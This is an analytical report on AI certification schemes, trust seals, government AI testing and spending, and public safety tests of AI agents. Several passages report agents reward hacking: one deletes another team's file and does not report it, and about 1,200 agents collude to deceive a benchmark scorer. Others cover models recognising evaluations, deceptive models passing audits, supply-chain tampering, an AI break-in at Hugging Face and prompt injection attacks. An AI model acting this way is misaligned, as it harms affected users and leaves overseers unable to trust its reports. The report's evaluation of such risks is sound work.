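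Suppose a model that sorts loan applications has to be right at least 95% of the time, and the tester draws 400 applications that the developer has never seen. A model whose true accuracy is 90% has less than one chance in a thousand of passing. A fairness score on a public dataset lacks this kind of retest on unseen data. The retest works as long as the 400 applications resemble those the model will process in use, so the choice of data matters as much as the pass mark.

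TÜV Austria currently certifies only supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples that people have already labelled, such as past loan applications marked "repaid" or "defaulted". That includes a great deal of industrial software but not the chatbots and agents that most people now mean by AI, whose answers often can't be scored against a single right one. The company says it will certify other kinds of model later.

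AIUC-1 starts from the agents. ElevenLabs' *What is AIUC-1*, by a company that holds the certificate, counts 51 requirements in six groups. Sigman (2026), in *What is AIUC-1*, who works for one of the scheme's auditors, gives the content of each group:

- data and privacy: rules on customer data, and safeguards against leaks and unauthorised training;
- security: defences against people who try to hijack the agent with hidden instructions;
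- safety: outside testing for harmful outputs, and human review of those that the system flags;
- reliability: tests for invented facts and for actions that the agent had no permission to take;
- accountability: named owners, approval procedures and plans for failures;
- society: barriers to using the agent for cyberattacks or threats to national security.

To certify a customer-service agent, AIUC's team would first review the firm's policies, documents and safeguards, list what is missing and help the firm fill the gaps. It would then attack the agent with simulated customers, who might beg for a refund they aren't entitled to, paste in text containing hidden commands, or ask for another customer's address. Finally, an auditor would examine the evidence and decide whether the firm conforms. Sigman estimates that the whole process takes four to eight weeks for most organisations. The certificate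 lasts 12 months, and AIUC must repeat the technical tests at least every three months to keep it valid (Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*).

The retests are the scheme's best feature, because an AI product can change several times a year and a quarterly test has a fair chance of catching a bad update that an annual audit would miss. Sensiba adds that AIUC also revises the standard every quarter, which should make it harder for firms to tune their products to the test, as carmakers did with an emissions test that stayed the same for years.

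Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, points out that the standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which of its products to submit and with which tools and data. A buyer who hears that a supplier "has AIUC-1" may therefore be using a different agent from the one that AIUC attacked in its tests. Zeltser also warns that documents alone can satisfy a requirement in the safety and society groups, which depend on judgement.

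### How much a pass tells a buyer

KPMG (2026) announced in August that aIQ Capture, an agent that interviews the firm's own staff to collect their expertise, had earned the certificate after more than 900 technical tests. That is a lot of testing by the standards of the other seals, but it leaves open what those tests can establish.

If an agent passed all 900 tests and they were a random sample of its future work, a buyer could be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than about one in 300 conversations. An agent that fails once in 1,000 conversations would have about a 41% chance of passing all 900 tests, and at 10,000 conversations a month it would fail about ten times. That is probably better than human staff manage at a refund desk, but it may be far too many failures for an agent that can move large sums of money. The tests aren't a random sample, though. Simulated attacks are harder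 than ordinary conversations, so the real failure rate may be lower, but a determined attacker keeps trying until something works.

KPMG itself seems clear about this. Aisha Tahirkheli of KPMG told CFO Dive that the certificate is "evidence of rigor" but doesn't eliminate risk.

More tests don't solve the separate problem of an agent that behaves well because it recognises the test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) examined whether models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Shown one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the test about 83% of the time (an AUC of 0.83), against 92% for people. Newer models are presumably better at it. A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave differently in it, but one that did would pass all 900 tests, the quarterly retests and the next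 year's audit.

An unreliable model would probably fail TÜV Austria's tests and has a fair chance of failing AIUC's. It might also fail the Know Center's assessment, which uses measures of fairness and robustness but takes place before the system is finished. A deceptive model could pass every scheme in the table. The six groups of AIUC-1 requirements don't single out deception by the agent itself, such as reporting a task as done after giving up on it. Checks on real use, like the road tests for cars, might catch such a model, but the closest these schemes come is the holder's own monitoring. Under the Know Center's rules, the holder submits a plan for monitoring itself, confirms that it is doing so, and keeps the results on file for five years, but it doesn't have to send them to anyone.

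### Examiners who also coach

AI seals are designed so that certifiers rarely refuse an applicant, although critics of applicant-pays certification look for refusals. AIUC helps an applicant fill its gaps before testing the agent. The Know Center points out weaknesses during the assessment, lets the applicant work on them and then reassesses those criteria. TRUSTIFAI offers the first review, the gap analysis and the technical inspection, and its co-owner TÜV Austria issues the certificate. An applicant that can't meet the requirements will usually run out of money or patience long before a certifier has to refuse it.

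TRUSTe, now called TrustArc, follows the same pattern. Its *Responsible AI Certification* gives clients an assessment, a gap analysis and "remediation insights", followed by a TRUSTe seal and an annual review. The assessment covers seven areas, including fairness, safety and reliability. TrustArc tells potential clients that the certificate will reduce "procurement friction" and strengthen trust in their brand. Given TRUSTe's history of skipped reviews, buyers might want to see the results of the annual reviews before relying on them.

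A certifier can reasonably help a vendor fix the problems it finds. If AIUC finds that an agent will hand out customers' addresses and helps the vendor stop it, the label has done what its supporters promise, and more than a bare refusal would have. The conflict of interest arises when the certifier must then assess the vendor it advised. International rules forbid accredited certifiers to consult on the management systems they certify, including those certified under ISO/IEC 42001. That scheme therefore has the strictest separation between adviser and examiner, but it never examines the model, and the schemes that do test the model separate the two roles less clearly.

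AIUC combines the most roles. It writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificate and sells insurance to the firms that hold it. Zeltser compares this to credit rating before the 2008 crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them, and cites Zack Korman's argument that the arrangement creates a conflict of interest at every step. AIUC's founders answer that the insurance counters this conflict, because AIUC loses money when a certified agent causes damage.

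Their answer holds if AIUC carries enough of the loss. Suppose a vendor pays 40 a year for the certificate and insurance together. A careful vendor's agent causes expected damage of 10 a year, and a careless vendor's causes 60. If the policy covers everything, AIUC gains 30 on the careful vendor and loses 20 on the careless one, so it has good reason to turn the careless one away. If exclusions and limits mean that the policy pays only a quarter of the damage, AIUC gains 37.5 on the first and 25 on the second, so it profits from certifying both. Buyers deciding how far to trust the certificate should therefore ask what the policy pays out on. Even under a generous policy, AIUC loses nothing from harm that nobody notices, such as an agent being slightly less helpful to customers with foreign names, because no one will file a claim.

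The AICPA, which has its own reputation to protect, joined with AIUC on an AI assurance certification while it was still dealing with the allegations about Delve's SOC 2 reports. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that the two organisations call the certification the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. Connecticut is trying a public route with a 2026 law that sets up a pilot of independent verification bodies for AI. The Gujarat experiment suggests looking at whether companies in the pilot choose and pay the bodies that check them, and whether anyone repeats those bodies' tests.

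### How people react to a seal

AI trust seals matter commercially only if they change what people buy. There is little direct evidence on AI, and most of it concerns what people say rather than what they buy.

For *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people and then surveyed 302 whose make-up matched the Swiss census, using the Swiss Digital Trust Label as their example. Interviewees felt that a label could ease their worries about what happens to their data, but they were less sure that it could tell them whether the AI worked well. They were right, because the Swiss criteria are firmest on data and vaguest on performance. Survey respondents rated AI in low-stakes and high-stakes uses, with and without the label. The label raised both their trust and their willingness to use the AI, and it did so more in high-stakes uses, even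 though a wrong answer does the most damage there.

Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024) tested AI trust seals in *In Seal We Trust?*, an online experiment whose analysis plan they had published in advance. Seals generally had no effect on people's trust in the AI, but trust did rise among participants who trusted the institution behind the seal. Participants most wanted seals showing that somebody had verified the system, yet they understood these seals least.

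The two results are closer than they look. Census-matched Swiss respondents looking at a Swiss label may well think highly of whoever stands behind it. A third study also suggests that the issuer's credibility matters. In *Bridging the Communication Gap*, Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025) showed 16 people two prototype labels that graded image-recognition models in the style of the EU energy label. One interviewee compared the experience to shopping for a washing machine and called the label "Very consumer-friendly, if what it says is true". The interviewees' trust depended most on the label's usability and the credibility of the body behind it, but they disagreed about whether that body had to be independent of the maker. The sample was small and unusual, since 14 of the 16 were men, almost all had practical experience with AI, and five may have worked with one of the researchers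 before.

If people respond to a seal because they trust its issuer, an established certifier's name can give a new AI seal credibility before the seal has any record of its own. This gives TÜV Austria an advantage over a start-up. It also creates a risk for buyers, who know the TÜV name from car inspections and lifts and may not realise that the various TÜVs are separate companies, or that skill in checking lifts doesn't transfer to checking chatbots.

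Fischer and colleagues suggest an explanation for the varying results, taken from the Wischnewski study. Labels may help most with systems that people find moderately trustworthy, and do little for those they already trust or reject. This is plausible, but Fischer and colleagues did not test it. If it is right, sellers of moderately trusted products would gain the most from a seal.

### What web seals did when people were really shopping

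Researchers have been testing website seals for longer than AI seals, and a few of their experiments recorded behaviour. Fischer and colleagues note that even the findings on website seals conflict, because the same research group first found that labels didn't increase trust in online shops and years later reported that they worked very well.

Kirlappos, Sasse and Harvey (2012), in *Why Trust Seals Don't Work*, had 60 experienced online shoppers rate six websites with and without seals while a camera tracked their eyes. Of these shoppers, 38% didn't notice any of the seals. Those who did notice a seal gave the site a significantly higher rating than the same site got without one. Many also misunderstood what the seals meant, and some thought a seal made any website legitimate.

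Hui, Teo and Lee (2007) tested behaviour in Singapore by running a survey under a real company's name, without telling respondents it was an experiment, and varying what the site displayed about privacy. More people disclosed their personal information when the site had a privacy statement, but a privacy seal made no difference.

By contrast, the largest test, *The Value of Third-Party Assurance Seals in Online Retailing* (Özpolat, Gao and colleagues, 2013), found that shoppers who saw a seal were more likely to complete a purchase than those who didn't, especially new customers and customers of small shops. It was a randomised experiment covering more than 250,000 shopping sessions at 493 online shops. The pattern fits Akerlof's account of brands, because a shopper who already knows the shop doesn't need the seal. A seller of seals ran the experiment, which is a reason for caution, but random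 assignment makes the result hard to explain away.

Seals probably earn a small premium from consumers who notice them and don't know the seller. In AI, they help young companies more than famous ones, because people don't choose ChatGPT or Gemini for a badge.

### When the reward doesn't depend on substance

None of the AI experiments tested whether a seal backed by demanding checks raised trust more than an empty one. In a survey, the label has only the researchers' description behind it, so any trust it adds comes from the label alone. The shoppers in the eye-tracking study raised their ratings even though they misunderstood what the seals stood for. If a label raises trust regardless of the checks behind it, a firm that spent little to earn its label gets the same *p* as one that rebuilt its product, and competition for that reward will favour the cheapest label that buyers recognise.

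Corporate buyers could behave differently, because they can demand the report. CPA Practice Advisor's *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard* lists help with customers' tenders and security reviews among the benefits of an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. A customer's form that has only a box for "certified" doesn't distinguish between certificates. Zeltser advises buyers to go further and find out which agent, model version and data the audit covered, ask for the latest quarterly results, and read how the vaguer requirements were tested.

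A small share of such buyers might be enough to make faking less profitable than honest certification. In the earlier example, a label was worth 10, an unsafe firm could fake its way past a loose check for 8, and becoming safe and certifying honestly cost 9, so faking was more profitable. Now suppose that some buyers read the report and pay nothing extra for a faked certificate. If one buyer in five does this, the faker's label is worth only 8 on average and faking earns nothing, while the honest firm still gains 1. Honest certification becomes more profitable than faking once careful readers make up more than a tenth of the market. Governments and large companies buy enough software to make up that share in at least some markets.

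The calculation assumes that a careful reader can tell the two certificates apart. A TÜV Austria report on a loan model, or a list of attacks that an agent withstood, gives that reader details to examine. But when a certificate covers management procedures, a faker's documents look much the same as an honest firm's, so careful reading doesn't help.

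## What governments have spent and given up for a trustworthy-AI brand

Praising trustworthy AI costs a government nothing, and a seal costs little more than a small office and a logo. By Spence's reasoning about signals, both are weak evidence that a government cares about safety, because one with no interest in safety can afford them too. Better evidence comes from what governments fund when money is short and from the policies they keep when industry objects.

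### Why the EU delayed its own rules

The EU backed its brand with a law, the AI Act, that imposes costs on the same European companies the brand is meant to help. The Act became law in August 2024 and gave developers of most high-risk systems, such as hiring software, until 2 August 2026 to comply.

They needed harmonised standards to do so, and in May 2023 the Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies to write them by April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's research service. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest are still in preparation. It was probably the easiest to write because one set of procedures can suit every developer, whereas experts have to work out limits on errors or bias separately for each use.

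The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a proposal published that November, would have started the high-risk rules once standards or other guidance were ready, with final dates in December 2027 and August 2028. The European Parliament and the national governments replaced this conditional start with fixed dates, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. Parliament approved the revised text on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the national governments followed on 29 June. The resulting law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), has been in force since 27 July.

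| Part of the AI Act | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Duty to tell people that they are dealing with a chatbot or a deepfake | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks in AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
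| High-risk AI inside products that other EU safety laws cover | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

Companies supply many of the experts who write standards, and fixed dates give these companies more reason to hurry than the Commission's version, under which late standards would have delayed the law. But the EU has already moved the date once because the standards were late, so companies may reasonably expect it to do so again.

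### What lawmakers loosened, kept and added

The exemption for systems already on the market could matter more than the delay. The AI Act already exempted high-risk systems sold before the deadline until their design changed significantly, and the new regulation makes clear that the exemption covers a whole type and model. A company that sells one copy of its hiring software in November 2027 can therefore keep selling identical copies to new customers for years without meeting the rules.

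Most AI products change often, so many will lose the exemption quickly. But the exemption rewards a company for leaving its product alone. If making the software fairer requires a significant change, the company has to weigh the improvement against the cost of complying with the whole Act. How often this happens will depend on which changes authorities count as significant.

Lawmakers also softened some duties. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough, only to take measures that support that understanding. By September 2027, the Commission must publish a template for the plans developers use to monitor their systems after sale, but it will be voluntary instead of compulsory. Developers must still do the monitoring, but inspectors will find it harder to compare plans in different formats.

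On one point, Parliament and the governments resisted the Commission, which had wanted to stop registering systems that operate in a high-risk area but that their developers judge not to be high-risk. They kept these systems in the public register and shortened the form. The register is useful to inspectors because a developer that wants to avoid the rules will naturally judge its system not to be high-risk.

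The new ban is stricter than much of the original Act. It covers image generators designed to undress people, and also general ones if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the developer lacks adequate safeguards. The safeguards must work against misuse the developer could reasonably foresee, including attempts to get around them. A written policy isn't enough, since anyone with the product can check whether the safeguards work. The ban therefore requires substantive safety work under the working test.

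### A retreat, or too little change

The Commission said it proposed the delay because standards were late, many countries had not set up the authorities and assessment bodies that the Act requires, and companies faced higher costs than expected. It estimated that its proposal would save between €297 million and €433 million in administrative costs.

These reasons have merit. For most high-risk uses, developers will assess their own compliance. A developer who did that in August 2026, with no standard to work from, would have produced documents arguing that the system was, for instance, "appropriately" accurate, and an inspector would have struggled to prove otherwise. Sixteen months of such self-assessments might not have made much software safer.

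The European Commission did no full impact assessment, saying the changes were technical and left no real options to compare. It estimated what companies would save but not what job applicants might lose while biased software stays outside the rules. Discrimination law still protects applicants, but they have to discover the bias first.

In *EU AI Act implementation*, an article for the ALFIE research project, Philip Haynes of the University of Brighton writes that some civil society groups see a retreat from hard-won rights. He notes that large technology companies lobbied for simpler rules and more time, and that the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, blamed excessive regulation for holding back AI in industry.

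European firms wanted a delay too, and in July 2025 more than 40 of them, including Airbus, ASML and the French AI developer Mistral, publicly asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act. Max Reddel had cited Airbus and ASML as models for a European AI industry known for reliability. Firms that expected the Act to earn them a premium would have had a reason to want it sooner. They may still want the brand eventually without wanting a legal duty that nobody can yet explain how to meet, but their request counts against the idea that European industry sees compliance as an advantage.

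The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo makes the opposite complaint in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), calling the changes "more cosmetic than real". Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that Brussels has only given itself more time. The description of the changes is largely right about their content, because the main requirements for high-risk systems will be much the same in December 2027 as they would have been in August 2026. That similarity also weakens the charge of retreat, since a government abandoning its standard would probably have cut the requirements while it had a majority for change.

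The part of the Act that the EU didn't delay is harder to interpret. The rules for general-purpose models fall mostly on American companies, while the delayed ones fall on thousands of European firms. The EU may have been protecting its own industry, but it may also have delayed the rules that still lacked standards, since developers of general-purpose models already had a code of practice to follow. Enforcing the rules for general-purpose models risks American retaliation. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that President Trump threatened the EU with "a very big price" after it announced a fine for Google under a different digital law.

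### Who will inspect AI in Europe

The CE record shows that a self-declared mark is only as reliable as the inspections that follow. The European AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models, many of the systems that the same developers build on them, and AI in the largest online platforms. Soares reports that the office has 145 staff in six teams, including 34 on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety.

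The Commission estimated that the office's new tasks under the Omnibus would need 53 people, of whom 15 could come from existing staff and 38 would be new. It put the cost at about €4.1 million in 2026 and €7.7 million in 2027. Accounts differ on whether the 38 have arrived. On 31 July, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) described the expansion as under way, but a day earlier Soares wrote that the posts still depended on the EU's 2027 budget. Both may be partly right, because the Commission planned to fund the first months by moving money within an existing programme and to ask for more later.

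Outside experts consider the office too small. The Swiss think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The regulation calls on the Commission to give the office adequate staff, but only in its preamble and subject to the EU's budget procedure, so the commitment isn't binding.

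National authorities will supervise most high-risk systems, including hiring software from ordinary suppliers, and their total resources are almost impossible to calculate. Countries had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025, but according to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, most were behind schedule a week before the deadline. The European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act* still marks some designations as awaiting final adoption. The law firm CMS warns in *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* that so many bodies may apply the rules inconsistently.

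How much two thousand authorities can enforce depends on whether their staff have been trained to test AI systems. The AI Act requires countries to give them adequate money, staff and equipment but doesn't say how much, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. When enforcement began in August, the European Commission reminded governments in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) that enforcement would depend on proper resources. The reminder is consistent with critics' expectation that countries will free-ride under a shared mark.

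### Two British programmes

The United Kingdom has no general AI law and no CE-style mark for AI. It funds a programme to promote the industry that sells assurance that AI can be trusted, and a separate programme to test what AI models can do.

In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology counted more than 524 companies in the British AI assurance market, worth about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. It thought the market could pass £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption fell, which would take growth of about 30% a year for eleven years. A government paper of November 2024 had forecast about £6.5 billion for 2035, so most of the larger figure seems to depend on those barriers falling.

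DSIT admits that independent checkers make up only a small part of this market. The government set aside £11 million for a fund to develop new ways of checking AI. In June 2026 it launched a consortium with BCS, the professional body for IT. According to Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026), the aim is to build trust and help the economy grow through responsible adoption. More and better checkers could make AI safer, particularly if the consortium raises professional standards. But the government would count growth in assurance firms' revenue as success whether the firms were strict or lenient.

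The AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the same department, has said it receives about £66 million a year. It does not issue certificates. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the institute's mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and says it had studied more than 30 leading systems in two years.

AISI also pays for research on making models safer. Its Alignment Project began in July 2025 with £15 million for outside researchers and had grown to £27 million by early 2026, when the first 60 projects received grants. Some of that money comes from OpenAI, Anthropic and other contributors. This is the clearest case of a government paying for alignment, which buyers can't see and which earns no seal.

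The EU AI Office has recruited more slowly than the UK's AISI, which can hire people of nearly any nationality and which its chair, Ian Hogarth, compared to a start-up inside government (Transformer, *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*). But AISI sees new models because companies agree to show them, whereas in the EU access has been compulsory where necessary since August 2026, as Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen told a member of Parliament (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*).

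### Singapore and South Korea

Singapore puts most of its visible effort into tools that companies use themselves. After AI Verify, it released Moonshot, a free kit for testing language models, and in 2025 it paired 17 organisations that use generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The pairings serve as both promotion and testing, since the firms gain customers and the customers learn something about their systems.

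Singapore also runs a safety institute at Nanyang Technological University, inside a research centre that the government founded in 2022 with S$50 million. In late 2024 the country's media regulator asked people from nine Asian countries to draw biased answers out of four language models in local languages, and published the results. The four included Singapore's own SEA-LION, which a government that cared only about its brand would have had good reason to leave out.

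South Korea opened an AI safety institute in November 2024, with plans for about 30 staff. Its basic AI law requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce risks, but the maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The law also gives certified products an advantage by telling public bodies to give them priority when buying AI for high-impact uses. Whether this improves safety depends on the certificates, and the AI+ certificate involves no test of the AI itself.

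| What the money or staff is for | EU | UK | Singapore | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promoting trust as an industry | No separate figure | £11 million fund, plus the consortium | No separate figure | No separate figure |
| Certification | Applicants will pay notified bodies | Customers pay private firms | Companies test themselves | Applicants pay, and public buyers favour holders |
| Inspection | 34 compliance staff in the AI Office; national staff unknown | Existing regulators, no separate figure | Existing regulators, no separate figure | Science ministry, with fines on hold |
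| Testing advanced models | 38 safety staff in the AI Office | About £66 million a year for AISI, which also covers research | Safety institute inside a S$50 million centre | Safety institute, about 30 posts planned |
| Research on making models safer | No separate figure | £27 million, partly from companies | Inside the same centre | No separate figure |

These figures can't be used to rank countries. Some are yearly budgets, others are one-off sums, and others are headcounts or plans. Singapore's centre also works on privacy technology, and the AI Office's six teams include people who promote AI as well as people who supervise it. The missing figures matter most, because the staff of Europe's national authorities could easily outweigh everything else in the inspection row.

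Spending comparisons are more reliable within one country than between countries. The UK spends about six times as much on AISI in a single year as it has put into its assurance fund altogether. This is evidence against critics' worry that promoting the assurance industry diverts effort from testing, at least for British public money.

### What the test of GPT-6 Astra achieved

AISI's December 2026 tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra are a good case for the working test because they concern behaviour and do not come with a label. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The models had to find a route and exploit it without human help. Both succeeded in every completed run, while an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

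Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the quickest taking 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. In April, AISI reported that the strongest model at the time had completed an easier, weakly defended AISI network in only 3 of 10 attempts.

The design avoids the weakness of the old car emissions test because the examiners didn't plant a solution in the network, so nobody can prepare one in advance. Success is also hard to fake, because the model has to actually break into the network. Failure is weaker evidence, because a model that recognised the test might hold back. The result for GPT-5.6 Sol is therefore less certain than the result for the two newer models.

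AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test and simulated no security team trying to stop them, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the results don't reflect the public versions, whose safeguards are on. The test therefore measured what the models can do rather than whether the product on sale is safe.

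Strictly speaking, the spending fails the working test, because AISI's measurements don't make either model behave better. The benefit has to come from what other people do with the result. AISI considers the result consistent with OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber risk, the top of the company's scale, which makes it harder for the company to argue later for weaker safeguards. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their defences at once. Doing so may protect people even from models that AISI never tests.

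Other AISI work passes this test more directly. OpenAI said in September 2025 that the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of ways around its safeguards against biological misuse, and that some led to engineering fixes. Those fixes protect the public whether or not anyone is testing. In September 2026 AISI found that GPT-6 Astra tampered with software supply chains without permission in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. This evaluation comes closer to alignment than Zero Energy does, because it measures what a model does unasked.

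### Brand or national security

AISI shows that a government will pay for safety work that no label rewards, but not that it does so to protect a brand. A state that fears cyberattacks and biological weapons would find out what the newest models can do even if nobody marketed trustworthy AI.

National security explains the work of Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) better than protecting the national brand does. A government guarding a British brand would test British products and look hardest at the qualities that customers worry about, such as fairness and privacy. AISI mostly tests American models, and it built its harder cyber tests in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre. In February 2025 the government renamed the institute, previously the AI Safety Institute, and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

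Prestige probably played a part too. The government founded the institute around the time it hosted the first international AI safety summit, in November 2023, and a respected laboratory helps persuade AI companies to open offices in London. A repaired safeguard protects people equally well whatever the government's motives, but those motives matter for predicting what it will keep funding if the security threat, or the political interest in it, fades.

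Accidents involving AI can explain the sense of urgency in the EU, but not its AI law. In July 2026 an agent running on two OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations during testing. The AI Office's power to fine developers of general-purpose models took effect days later, but lawmakers had fixed that date in 2024, when cyberattacks by AI agents were still mostly hypothetical.

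If security is what motivates governments to test AI, they will test least for failures that don't threaten it, such as hiring software that marks down women. AISI has dropped bias from its priorities, the EU has delayed its rules for hiring software until December 2027, and nobody knows how many inspectors will enforce them. Fairness is one of the qualities the trustworthy-AI brand was supposed to sell, but so far it has received much less public testing than hacking has.

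## What AI companies do beyond what their certificates require

Where governments don't test AI, buyers depend on what developers do voluntarily. Several leading developers hold a certificate for how they manage AI, and outside testers now publish how often their models misbehave, so buyers can compare the certificates with the test results.

### Who holds ISO/IEC 42001

Anthropic (2025) announced in January that it had an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for its AI management system. One of its help pages lists the certificate under commercial products, such as Claude for Work, and sends users of the free or personal versions to a separate page. Microsoft holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat, assistants that rely heavily on models other companies train. Google has announced certification for its cloud platform and for Gemini in its office software.

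It is less clear whether OpenAI holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. EFROS, a website that tracks suppliers' compliance, found none in May 2026. StackPosture, a similar tracker, marked one as verified on 10 June. Both could be right if OpenAI obtained it in between. But OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), updated on 28 July, lists three audit programmes for its enterprise products, and ISO/IEC 42001 isn't one of them.

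### How often their agents cheat

Gray Swan, an AI security start-up, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests, in December 2026. One test covers reward hacking, which means cheating to pass the checks on a task instead of doing it properly. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

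The test runs each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that they stay out of training data. It has tested 20 models, including these:

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
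| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated nearly eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon, another Google model. A certificate for the organisation would be the same for either model, so a buyer who relied on it could not tell them apart. Anthropic's certificate predates both Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, and Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Opus 5.5. OpenAI, the only company whose certificate is in doubt, made the four models with the lowest cheating rates.

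Defenders of management standards can reply that good procedures may be how Google spotted the problem with Flash and reduced it in Gemini 4. Google may instead have decided that Flash, its cheaper line, needed less safety training, which ISO/IEC 42001 would permit with a written justification. A buyer can't tell from the certificate which of these happened.

The comparison also can't show whether certification makes models cheat less. Testing that would require many certified and uncertified developers that were otherwise alike, but only a handful of companies build models at this level.

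### What so small a comparison leaves open

With 25 scenarios, each one is worth four percentage points. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%, almost exactly Claude Fable 5.2's score. Faisal gives the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 as 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of the leading models could easily change in a rerun. The gap between Google's two models is much less likely to reverse, because it is equivalent to constant cheating in about 14 scenarios.

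Agents can also fail in ways other than cheating. Gray Swan separately tests prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, and Google's newest models were among the most resistant. The attacks succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon in 2.3% of cases, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report.

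Britain's AI Security Institute tested older models and found a different order among the companies. It gave each model 475 runs at cybersecurity tasks and counted any banned shortcut as cheating. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that OpenAI's models cheated in 11.4% to 14.1% of runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%.

Cheating by AI agents is hard to detect because human inspectors and AI judges both make mistakes. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids this problem by planting loopholes in the tasks, so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. However, an agent may also find a loophole nobody planted.

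An agent that scores low for cheating when it works alone may still cheat in a team. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too, including models that rarely cheated on their own. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. The break-in at Hugging Face in July also began in a group of agents. Faisal reports that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to work separately, exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive a benchmark's automatic scorer.

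These scores, like certificates, are less reliable when models recognise that they are being tested. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on this problem.

Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Its conflict of interest is still smaller than that of most certifiers, because developers don't pay for the published scores and can't block bad ones. Its co-founder Zico Kolter told TechCrunch that he hoped the tracker would lead companies to compete on safety as well as ability. A public table of results could encourage this more directly than a label, since a score of 62.8% is more embarrassing than a missing certificate.

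### Safety scores that follow ability

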